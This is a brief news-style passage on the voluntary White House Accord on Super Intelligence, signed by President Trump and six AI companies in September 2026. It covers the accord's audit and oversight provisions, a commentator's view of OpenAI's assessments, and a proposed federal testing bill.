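President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is weaker than a law because it is voluntary. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. Anthropic says it pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

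OpenAI says its new assessments support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thinks they plausibly satisfy the accord but fall short of an earlier promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. If Mowshowitz is right, the accord commits OpenAI to less than Altman had offered 17 days before. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would put testing requirements into federal law, and a leader of the House AI caucus has called for a committee vote on it.
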